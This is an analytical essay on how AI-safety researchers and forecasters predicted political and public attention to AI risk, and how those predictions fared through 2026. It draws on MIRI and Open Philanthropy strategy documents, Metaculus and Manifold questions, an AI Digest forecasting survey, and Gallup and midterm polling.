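A commenter called JWS offered four explanations. Many people in the field were libertarians from the San Francisco Bay Area who thought governments did not know what they were doing. Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* had put them off politics. Those who expected a very fast takeoff thought nothing governments did would matter. And many saw AI risk purely as a technical problem.

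The libertarian explanation is less convincing than it looks. Barnett said he broadly shared that background, and it led him to expect governments to regulate any frightening new technology, though not always thoughtfully. He quoted Yudkowsky's own complaint about the "many silent deaths of regulation". Someone who thinks officials are clumsy and overcautious should expect them to write bad rules rather than none. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Yudkowsky calls politics an important subject in the essay and warns only against using it to learn how to reason. JWS replied that readers had taken the essay further than Yudkowsky did.

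The other two explanations fit the older documents better. In the 2011 debate, the fast takeoff Yudkowsky described would have left governments no time to act, and later forecasters treated AI mostly as a question about computers and algorithms. JWS complained that Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines and Tom Davidson's model of takeoff included no way for politics to affect the outcome, and wanted that limitation stated "in glowing neon letters".

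Martin suggested a psychological cause. If you thought in 2021 that AI would obviously transform the world within decades, and you saw governments doing nothing, you would probably conclude that they were incapable of acting. But officials may not have seen what was obvious to you. Psychologists call it the fundamental attribution error when we attribute behaviour to people's character that their circumstances explain better. This would explain why ChatGPT changed so much, since it put some of the evidence in front of officials who had never read a paper on AI. It also implies that officials will react to what they can see, which may not be the danger that worries researchers most.

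### "Too successful too soon"

Earlier in 2023, soon after the extinction statement, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum had warned that campaigners might have been "too successful too soon". Its author thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. If by 2028 AI had brought many benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, the author argued, people would remember 2023 as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that warned of economic collapse. The politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed and harder to win back just as the real danger was approaching.

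The author advised saying openly that nobody knew the dates, and working with researchers who studied AI's present harms, because they were likely to look right in five years. The author also predicted significant pushback, reasoning that most AI researchers probably still did not think the danger was serious and imminent.

Barnett thought the worry about crying wolf was overdone. Even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, he expected AI to be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of raising a false alarm. The author found this plausible. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a public that enjoys impressive and apparently harmless products may conclude that the warnings were foolish. As a likely alternative, the commenter suggested that job losses and misinformation would turn people against AI without making the most dangerous systems any safer.

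The warning allows for political attention and AI capability changing at different speeds, which few forecasts before ChatGPT had done. Its prediction of pushback came true within about a year, much sooner than in the 2028 scenario. That scenario now looks less likely, because AI has advanced very quickly since 2023 and people have had little reason to find the subject silly.

### MIRI turns to politics

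MIRI told its supporters in December 2020 that its main research effort had largely failed. In January 2024 its new chief executive announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

Malo Bourgon wrote that policy-makers and the public had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than he and his colleagues at MIRI expected, and that the responses had been "pretty reasonable". Yudkowsky's essay calling for a worldwide halt was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. Bourgon took part in one of Chuck Schumer's Senate forums, which Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that at the start of 2023, MIRI would not have predicted that level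 of interest.

MIRI adopted its new plan only partly because its leaders had changed their minds about politics. They had also become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they expected. That pessimism alone could have led them to turn to policy work. Bourgon said that both views had changed, but he still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) likewise described its leaders as more hopeful about governments only "relatively speaking".

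One staff member disagreed in a note to Bourgon's post, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research and that influencing decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, the doubt about regulation looks right for Congress, which has passed no general law on AI safety, though the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

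MIRI explained its approach to communications in May 2024. Its staff feared that ordinary politics would reduce any law to "ineffective compromises". They believed governments would pass strong enough laws only if politicians really understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. So they decided to say that directly, and rejected advice to be more diplomatic. They wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider reasonable, rather than shift it. Their main audience was policy-makers and their advisers, but they also addressed the public because elected politicians want to please voters. At the start of 2024, MIRI had only two people working on communications.

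MIRI kept most of its pessimism, but its reasons changed. In 2013 Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could explain the danger to a president. By 2024 his colleagues thought they could explain it, but worried about what politicians would do next. That worry is close to Durland's objection to Barnett.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Berger (March 2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy was "surprised by the degree of public interest" in AI, but not by the technology. That surprise fits the funder's earlier documents, which hardly mention voters.

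Open Philanthropy chooses causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. The surge of attention in 2023 had made AI risk less neglected as a topic of conversation, but Berger still saw little money from other philanthropists. The problem had also become more tractable, since governments were holding summits and setting up safety institutes. He planned to roughly double spending on global catastrophic risks, including AI and pandemics, over the next few years if his staff could find good enough projects. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund, a large rival funder, had also left good projects without money in late 2022, so the planned increase doesn't show exactly how much the politics of 2023 changed his mind.

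The review also suggests that the funder did not expect attention to AI to surge in the early 2020s, since it would probably have hired ahead of one. Between 2019 and 2022 its grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold, while the staff who made them only doubled. Berger admitted that he had hired too slowly to use the opportunities that arose when AI became salient. The funder's grantees were better prepared, and Berger thought policy-makers would have moved more slowly without them. He had an interest in thinking so, but many grantees had been working on the subject for years when politicians took it up.

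Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor had vetoed a bill that required developers to assess their models' risks, and Schumer's forums had led to no meaningful legislation. A well-organised lobby had formed against safety rules. France had renamed the next summit in the Bletchley series the AI Action Summit and sidelined safety. Berger wrote that he "didn't predict this degree of countermobilization".

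Berger thought some opposition was easy to explain, because more money and national power now depended on AI and campaigners had raised the alarm when there had been no large public harm. The forum post on premature success had described a similar problem. Berger also wondered whether safety advocates had overreached, and noted that the first version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful opponents.

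The federal government reversed course in 2025. In January, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The *2025 AI Action Plan* called for leading American open models and more computing power for start-ups and academics. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to revive his effort to stop states from regulating AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, and in December Trump signed an order against state AI laws with Cruz beside him. These events support people like Durland, who doubted that attention would produce lasting safety policy. At least for that year, they also count against Barnett's expectation that rules would tighten as AI improved. They do not support the assumption that humanity would be inattentive, because the administration cared a great deal about AI and wanted more of it, much as James Miller had feared in 2013. Tech Policy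 Press' *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026* described AI as no longer an "emerging" policy issue by the end of 2025. The reversal was not necessarily final, since in 2026 Techdirt was complaining that the administration would not let anyone see its AI rulebook.

### Retrospectives from 2026

By 2026 few people in the field were saying that nobody cared about AI, but many were saying that people cared for reasons other than the field's own. *Have we already lost?*, a series reviewing the AI safety plans of 2024, described the American public as incredibly sceptical of AI because of power use and lost jobs, not catastrophic risk. It still counted this as grounds for optimism, since voters in both parties wanted to slow dangerous development. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reported that more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against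 data centres. None of the well-known pre-ChatGPT lists of what might trigger political attention to AI had included data centres.

People disagreed about what to do with this kind of attention. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that fears about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance connect naturally with the fear of losing control of AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argued that the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model had opened a brief window of attention, but that policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht argued that AI's political salience was rising with no bill to attach it to, and could fade without popular policy ideas.

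Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI thought the field had been too timid. People had advised the group to talk to politicians about current issues instead of extinction, and Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, wrote that they were wrong. In a little over a year, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign for binding regulation. That is a high rate, up to about three in four, though the lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably the most sympathetic. The supporters were still less than a tenth of Parliament, which has more than 1,400 members across its two houses.

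Miles Brundage wrote in 2017 that practical policy work would "likely be years" from becoming critical, but by the time he wrote *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he thought time was short. He recalled there his earlier view that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, and said the country was well behind. That deadline was a goal, so missing it is not evidence that he forecast badly. He now hoped to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that slower progress would have allowed, and was unsure whether even that was possible.

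Berger wrote less about politics in his next annual review, the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He wrote that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. The organization's grants for technical safety research had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

### Expectations against outcomes

The table shows how well the main earlier views matched events up to late 2026. "Audience" means whose attention the writer expected, and "content" means what the writer expected those people to worry about or do. "Open" means events have not yet settled the matter.

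| View | Timing | Trigger | Audience | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2011–2017 | Wrong if hearings and summits count; open if only adequate action counts | Right so far that no sign of AGI would convince everyone; wrong about a film | Doubtful: he thought leaders could not grasp the danger, but some described it in 2023 | Open: he expected governments to respond badly |
| Sinick, 2013 | Open | Partly right: scientists persuaded some leaders, but after ChatGPT | Right about officials | Open |
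| Wei Dai, 2013 | Open | None given | Right about elites | Open: he expected a late scramble |
| Miller, 2013 | Right | Right for chip controls; wrong for 2023 | Right about governments | Right about rivalry with China |
| Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy, 2016–2019 | Right in direction; no date | Right but vague: progress in AI | Right about officials; surprised by the public | Feared early regulation, but Congress passed little |
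| Christiano, 2018 | Right so far | Wrong for 2023, which came before any boom | Wrong for 2023: few voters ranked AI first | None given |
| Yang, 2018 | Wrong | Wrong: self-driving trucks | Wrong about voters in 2020 | Right that jobs would be a major worry |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | A year late | Wrong: propaganda | Wrong: no such mass movement formed | Partly right: chip controls and patchy rules |
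| Hobbhahn, 2022 | Right: before 2030 | Partly right: everyday harms | Wrong that loss of control would rarely reach legislators | Partly right: lobbying has weakened regulation |

It is too early to tell whether Jonah Sinick, who expected early interest, or Wei Dai, who expected a late scramble, was right about timing, because that depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2045, the hearings of 2023 came 22 years ahead of it, but if it arrives in 2028, they came only five years ahead, which may not be long enough to negotiate a treaty.

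Some of the wrong entries are forecasts that events contradicted, such as Kokotajlo's prediction of a quiet 2023 and Yang's prediction that truck drivers would lose their jobs. People who make such mistakes can learn which part of their reasoning failed.

Other surprises came from questions nobody had asked. The older documents don't estimate the chance that a consumer product would set off a political response, that an organised lobby would form against safety rules, or that data centres would become a local election issue. Berger said he had not predicted the countermobilisation, but he had not forecast that it would be weak either. Better judgement about the old questions would not have helped him much. He would have needed somebody to go through the ways political attention might arrive, spread and turn hostile, and estimate how likely each was.

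The same community did better at forecasting technology. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote down predictions for AI in 2025, which Matthews called extremely accurate in *The AI people have been right a lot*.

### Remembering what one expected

Many of these reassessments rely on memory. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Somebody who says today that a political reaction to AI was always likely may be making the same mistake.

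People usually overestimate in hindsight how well they foresaw events, so an admission of surprise is better evidence than a claim of foresight. This makes Bourgon's statement that MIRI would not have predicted the Senate's interest fairly believable, although it also gave him a respectable explanation for changing strategy. Martin wrote that by 2023 AI governance had gone better than 98% of the outcomes some people had thought possible, and better than about 60% of the outcomes he had thought possible himself. He could also point to a 2020 post in which he had argued that people underrate strong responses to crises, which is better evidence than either percentage because it predates these events.

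Older documents also offer mixed evidence for Berger's claim that the technology had not caught Open Philanthropy off guard. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of transformative AI supports it. But Cotra had brought her median date forward by ten years in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. At least one of the funder's main forecasters had therefore already found AI moving faster than she expected. No similar series of dated estimates exists for political attention, so nobody can check in the same way how much the politics surprised the staff.

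## 2023 to 2026: explicit forecasts of political attention and how they fared

On 17 May 2023, the day after Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee, Metaculus opened one question on whether both candidates would discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debates and another on when concern about AI would go mainstream in the United States. Metaculus (2023) also linked the two questions, so that people could give different dates for mainstream concern depending on what happened in the debates. Forecasts of political attention to AI were rare before ChatGPT. There have since been enough to form a short record, and most of those about voters have been too high.

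### The 2024 presidential debates

Donald Trump debated Joe Biden in June 2024 and Kamala Harris in September. Harris said in passing that America should win the race on AI, but the candidates never really discussed the subject, so Metaculus' *Will AI be meaningfully discussed by both candidates* (2023) resolved as No. The final estimate from 197 forecasters was 0.7%, but this shows little foresight because the question didn't close until 31 October, when anyone who had watched the debates already knew the answer.

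The question's *baseline score*, which was −24.9, gives a better idea of what forecasters thought earlier. Metaculus takes the probability p that a forecaster gave to the outcome that actually happened, calculates

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

and averages the result over the time the question was open. Somebody who says 50% throughout scores 0, and somebody who is certain and right scores 100. The forecasters therefore did worse than if they had tossed a coin. A score of −24.9 is what a person would get by giving No a 42% chance, and Yes a 58% chance, every day for seventeen months.

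For much of that time the actual forecasts must have been higher than 58%, because the last few weeks pulled the average score up. If the estimate stood at 0.7% from the September debate onwards, about a tenth of the question's life, those weeks would have scored about 99. For the overall average to be −24.9, the earlier forecasts would have had to score about −38 on average, which corresponds to a 62% chance that both candidates would discuss AI. The combined forecast still beat the participants' own forecasts on average, as shown by its positive *peer score* of 24.1.

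Altman's hearing, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement all came in May 2023, so a forecaster who took that month as typical would have expected far too much political attention to AI in the following year. A debate also has room for only a dozen or so subjects, and the moderators choose most of them.

A play-money market on Manifold, *Will AI be a major topic during the 2024 presidential debates*, had stricter rules and also resolved as No. A Yes required a moderator to ask at least two distinct questions about AI in one debate, or a candidate to bring AI up, every candidate to then speak about it, and one of them to name it at least three times. A question about jobs lost to automation counted only if the moderator mentioned AI, so the 2019 exchange between Andrew Yang and Elizabeth Warren might well have failed the test.

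### Mentions at the White House

Forecasters came much closer on a simple count of elite attention. In February 2024, odelaney and PeterWildeford (2024) asked in *How many times will "artificial intelligence" be mentioned* how often the phrase would come up in White House press briefings that year. The community estimated 20.5 mentions, and the actual count was 19, about one every three weeks.

This is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Only 19 people took part, and the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, so they could adjust their estimates as the year's briefings took place. A running count is easier to extrapolate than a debate, where the outcome depends on a few questions on a single evening.

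In one set of estimates, 62 Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance that a president would mention existential risk from AI in a State of the Union address before 2030, and 67% before 2040. No president had done so before 2025.

### A date that kept moving away

The Metaculus question *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023) is harder to score. In July 2025 the median forecast was 26 April 2026, and the middle half of the probability ran from July 2025 to October 2027. The median then moved to August 2026 and, by November 2025, to 8 December 2026.

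This median moved more than seven months later in about four months, so the wait grew from about nine months to about thirteen. The passage of time alone would explain about four months of that shift if mainstream concern had the same chance of arriving every month, because each month without it would push the median one month later. The rest of the shift suggests that forecasters decided they had underestimated how long the public would take to care.

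Part of the shift may have come from outdated forecasts. In July 2025 the community forecast still put a quarter of its probability on dates up to 5 July of that year, so some forecasters had evidently not revisited the question for a while. When they update or withdraw their forecasts, the median can jump without any news.

Whether 8 December 2026 was a good guess depends on what "mainstream" means in the question's title. Pew found in August 2023, three months after the question opened, that most Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, so by that measure the issue was already mainstream. If "mainstream" means that an appreciable share of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, that had not happened by July 2026.

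### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, provides the clearest evidence that AI capabilities and political attention to AI advance on different timelines. Around the start of 2025, 421 people responded with forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of the year. The research organisation Epoch AI later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

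AI Digest recruited most of the forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X. Of these forecasters, 73% had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, whose model of AI timelines left out politics, came third in the final ranking, and Peter Wildeford came fourteenth.

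The forecasters predicted scores on five *benchmarks* (standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems), company revenue, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem. The last column below shows the actual change as a percentage of the change the median forecaster expected, so 100% means the forecast was exactly right.

| What they forecast | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual change ÷ expected change |
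|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
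| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. They underestimated Cybench scores, partly because many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. They also underestimated revenue. The baseline revenue figure they were shown was a few months old, but Epoch AI calculated that they would still have guessed too low with a current one.

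The survey also asked about the danger ratings that OpenAI gave its own models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance for models acting autonomously, and it raised both. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", and it raised that too. (OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, during the year.)

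2025 gave the public more reason to notice AI than the forecasters expected. AI systems improved about as fast as they had predicted, or faster, AI companies earned nearly twice as much as predicted, and OpenAI judged its own models more dangerous than predicted. Yet the share of people naming technology rose by only about a seventh of what the median forecaster had expected. The same people forecast both the technology and the public's response over the same twelve months, and they were wrong mainly about voters. If AI had made little progress that year, we could not have drawn that conclusion from a low figure, because the forecasters might have been right about how voters react to AI and wrong about the technology.

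A few of those who gave figures above 5% explained that they expected job losses and growing worry about AI safety to make public attention spike. Epoch AI's analyst compared this to overestimating the importance of his own technology, which economists often accuse him of doing.

### How much the survey can bear

A result of 0.625% is roughly six people in Gallup's monthly sample of about 1,000 adults. It is also less exact than it looks. *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a Manifold market on the same question, used the average of Gallup's latest four months. Gallup rounds to whole percentages and prints an asterisk below 0.5%, so the average depends on the value given to each asterisk. Two months at 1% and two asterisks counted as 0.25% each would give 0.625%, but so would one month at 1% and three asterisks counted as 0.5% each.

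Even allowing for all this, the forecast of 2% was too high. Four months of interviews have a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point at these levels, so the true figure was almost certainly below 1%. The margin also means that the small rise from 0.38% could be chance, and public salience may not have grown at all.

A more serious limit is that many people probably did not think hard about this question. Epoch AI suspected that they picked a round number, such as 1% or 2%, to mean that attention would grow but stay small. If so, they were roughly right. They also had far better data on benchmarks, where they could extend an existing trend.

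Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. For technology as the top problem, 73% of the 111 valid ranges contained the answer, which is slightly below 80% but closer to it than the results for Cybench (70%) and revenue (58%). Respondents who gave ranges therefore judged their uncertainty about public attention fairly well, even though their best guesses tended to be too high.

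Other forecasters did better on the same question. Ten members of a Harvard student group on AI safety estimated 1.24% in February 2025, according to Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* (2025). Traders in the Manifold market had earlier given about even odds that the figure would exceed 1%, and an 18% chance that it would exceed 5%. Each group leaned too high, but the students' error was less than half that of the survey's median.

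The survey covers one year and one indicator, and most of its respondents already thought AI was extremely important. It does not rule out that public salience eventually follows capability. Voters might react after a delay of several years, or only once AI passes a level of capability it had not reached in 2025.

### Gallup's readings for 2026

AI kept advancing in 2026, but the answers to Gallup's question hardly changed. From January to July, the technology category stayed below 0.5% every month except April, when it reached 1%. Gallup's detailed figures for July imply that about three of the 1,200 people interviewed gave such an answer. In the same survey, 12% named immigration, 11% the economy in general, and 11% the cost of living.

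The answers for other subjects changed a lot over those months. The share naming the war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April, then fell to 3% in July. Nothing about AI had a comparable effect in the first half of 2026.

### The midterm elections

GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* predicted that AI itself would become a "kitchen-table issue" for the first time in the elections of 3 November 2026, through its effects on prices, jobs and political power. Few of the congressional staff Punchbowl News polled in April had expected voters to care that much about AI.

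The staff's forecasts were more accurate. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,062 adults for Pew about a month before the vote. Their report, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, described an election shaped by general dissatisfaction, Trump's unpopularity, the economy and the conflict with Iran. Gallup's October survey found similar priorities, with the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reported that 50% of registered voters called the economy extremely important, and 50% said the same of healthcare.

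AI did appear in some of the October results. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 35% of respondents counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported this figure along with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the Iran war. These figures probably cover only registered voters, because EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gave slightly lower figures for all adults in the same survey.

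Respondents could choose as many issues as they liked, which may help explain why more than a third of voters picked a subject that hardly anyone names when Gallup asks the open question. The shares for the five issues above add up to 337%, so the average voter picked more than three of them. When voters could pick only one issue, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported on election day that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for every other subject. *Factbox-Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reported that 48% of registered voters chose the cost of living in a single-answer Reuters/Ipsos survey from the last days of the campaign.

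The table puts several 2026 results in order, from questions about AI alone to the open question about everything.

| What the pollster asked | AI or data centres | A leading issue, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Are guardrails for AI important? (Quinnipiac, September) | 91% | None |
| Is AI developing too quickly? (AP-NORC, September) | 64% | None |
| Is this among the most important issues for your vote? (AP-NORC, October) | 35% | Economy, 85% |
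| Is this extremely important to your vote? (Gallup, October) | 30%, for building data centres | Iran war, 47% |
| What is the most important problem? (Gallup, July) | Under 0.5%, for technology | Government or poor leadership, 28% |

AI does worse when the question makes it compete with more of the other issues. A reader who looked only at the top two rows would expect AI to have dominated the campaign.

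### Data centres and campaign money

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, did more than chatbots to bring AI into local politics. Hundreds of community groups were organising against data centres, and Quinnipiac's September poll found that 72% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their own community, while 21% supported it. EconoTimes quoted Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac's business school as saying that public acceptance of AI is tested when it takes up a physical location.

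People can oppose a local data centre without it mattering much to their vote. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. If that sample is comparable to the one that measured opposition, more than half of the people who oppose a local data centre do not consider the issue extremely important, even if all of the 30% are opponents. Thirty per cent is still a striking share for a kind of building that few voters had an opinion about in 2022. Environmental concern may be part of the reason. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effect on the environment.

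Companies and donors cared about AI policy far more than the average voter did. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. This spending is good evidence of elite attention but poor evidence of public salience, because a group can help elect a friendly candidate with advertisements about prices or immigration that never mention AI.

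### Why AI ranks so low

Bigger problems, such as the war and petrol prices, may have crowded AI out of second or third place on the list, as can happen in Wlezien's model, but they can't explain why AI was almost absent in every month. Gallup's monthly table allows a rough test of this. In February 2026, mentions of fuel prices, the war in the Middle East and technology were each below 0.5%. Mentions of technology were highest in April, when mentions of the war also peaked. Mentions of immigration fell from 20% in February to 8% in May, with no corresponding rise in mentions of technology.

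Voters may also see no party to vote for on AI. Labow reported that in the AP-NORC survey of September 2026, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Similar shares of both parties' supporters wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. When supporters agree and neither party has an advantage, candidates have little reason to argue about AI in a campaign. This explanation fits the midterms well. It fits the answers to Gallup's question less well, because people can name a problem that no party will solve, although they tend to name problems that politicians and the press are talking about.

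The best-supported explanation is that most people do not yet expect AI to hurt them personally. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete. That was up seven points from a year earlier, but nearly three-quarters were still not worried. Most adults, by comparison, thought AI was developing too quickly. People can believe that AI is bad for the country while worrying more about everyday expenses such as rent. Data centres also fit this explanation, because people who live near one can see it.

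If that is right, public salience should rise with the share of workers who fear for their own jobs. There is no sign of a link so far. That share rose by seven points in a year while Gallup's technology category stayed flat, and only 1% of respondents named unemployment or jobs in July 2026.

Polls taken at different times cannot settle this, because so much else changes between them. A better test would be an experiment in which a pollster tells some randomly chosen respondents that AI will probably change their own line of work within two years, tells others that one of the parties has a plan for AI, and then asks everyone Gallup's question. If the message about work led more people to name AI and the message about the party did not, the lack of personal harm would be the likelier explanation. But one message in a survey is much weaker than a year of news, so it would prove little if neither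 message had an effect.

### Forecasts for 2028

Several forecasters expect this to change by the 2028 presidential election. The boldest is Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who predicted in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy would be the most important issue of that election. He admitted that most Americans would find the idea absurd and that AI had played no part in the 2024 election.

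McGuire based his argument on two studies, which had found that the abilities of leading models were doubling about every four months. At that rate, they would double eight times in the 32 months before the election, making the best models about 250 times more capable. He expected these models to eliminate jobs, help criminals write malware or engineer viruses, and let the government analyse data on every citizen. He thought these harms would become personal to voters, of whom 46% already had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones. He expected the resulting pressure to end the American policy of hardly regulating AI.

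Several of these steps are plausible, though polls suggest that the step from national worry to personal harm has been missing. But McGuire treats the rate of technical progress as a guide to the speed of the political reaction, and the record since 2024 doesn't support this. If capabilities doubled every four months from the start of 2024, they had grown about 180-fold by July 2026. Gallup's technology category reached 1% in the spring of 2024 and was below 0.5% in July 2026.

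McGuire also set no threshold for "most important". On Gallup's question, AI would have to overtake complaints about the government, which 28% of respondents named in July 2026. If the share naming technology doubled every four months from about 0.25% that month, it would reach 32% by November 2028, after seven doublings, and McGuire would be right. His forecast therefore requires salience to start growing as fast as capability immediately, after years of no growth.

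Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), which opened in June 2025, asked what share of Americans would name AI or technology as the most important problem in January 2028. The forecasters' estimate fell from 19.3% in August 2025 to 11.7% by July 2026. The number of forecasters shown also fell, from 136 to 96, so some of the drop may have come from people leaving rather than changing their minds.

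Forecasters who expected a lower figure gave good reasons. In most of Gallup's 2026 surveys, fewer than 0.5% of respondents named technology, despite three years of rapid progress in AI. Even the largest issues got modest shares, although respondents could name several issues. One forecaster thought the public was focused on the economy, immigration and the government.

Even the reduced estimate of 11.7% is very high. It would have put AI level with immigration in July 2026 and slightly ahead of the cost of living. The estimate agrees quite well with a Manifold market listed beside *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*, in which traders gave an even chance that AI would be among voters' top three issues in 2028.

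Rapid growth of this kind is possible. Hardly anyone mentioned the coronavirus in Gallup's February 2020 survey, but nearly half of respondents did in April. An attack by an AI system or a sudden wave of layoffs might cause similar growth in mentions of AI, and nobody can rule out such an event before 2028.

A small chance of a crisis is not enough to justify a forecast of 11.7%, however. Metaculus reports the median, so the forecast means that AI is as likely to finish above 11.7% as below it. As an invented example, if there were a 20% chance of a crisis in which 30% of people named AI, and only 1% named it otherwise, the average would be 6.8% but the median would be 1%. To get a median of 11.7%, a forecaster has to think that a very large rise in the share of people naming AI is about as likely as not.

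Forecasters' record suggests that the January 2028 forecast may be too high. They overestimated the chance that candidates would debate AI, and in the AI Digest survey they expected several times more growth in public salience than occurred. They have also repeatedly moved their predicted date of mainstream concern later. If the January 2028 forecast overestimates growth by the same proportion as the survey did, only 15% of the expected rise will happen, and the result will be about 2%. This correction is crude because it relies on one year's error by a similar group of people, and AI in 2028 may affect voters in ways that AI in 2025 did not.

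McGuire also predicted that AI would "force itself onto the political agenda in 2028" and that substantial changes in policy were coming. This weaker prediction concerns elite attention and is much easier to believe. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, and by 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were calling for a national halt to building data centres until strong rules were in place. Candidates from both parties could spend much of 2028 arguing about such proposals even if voters decide the election on grocery prices.
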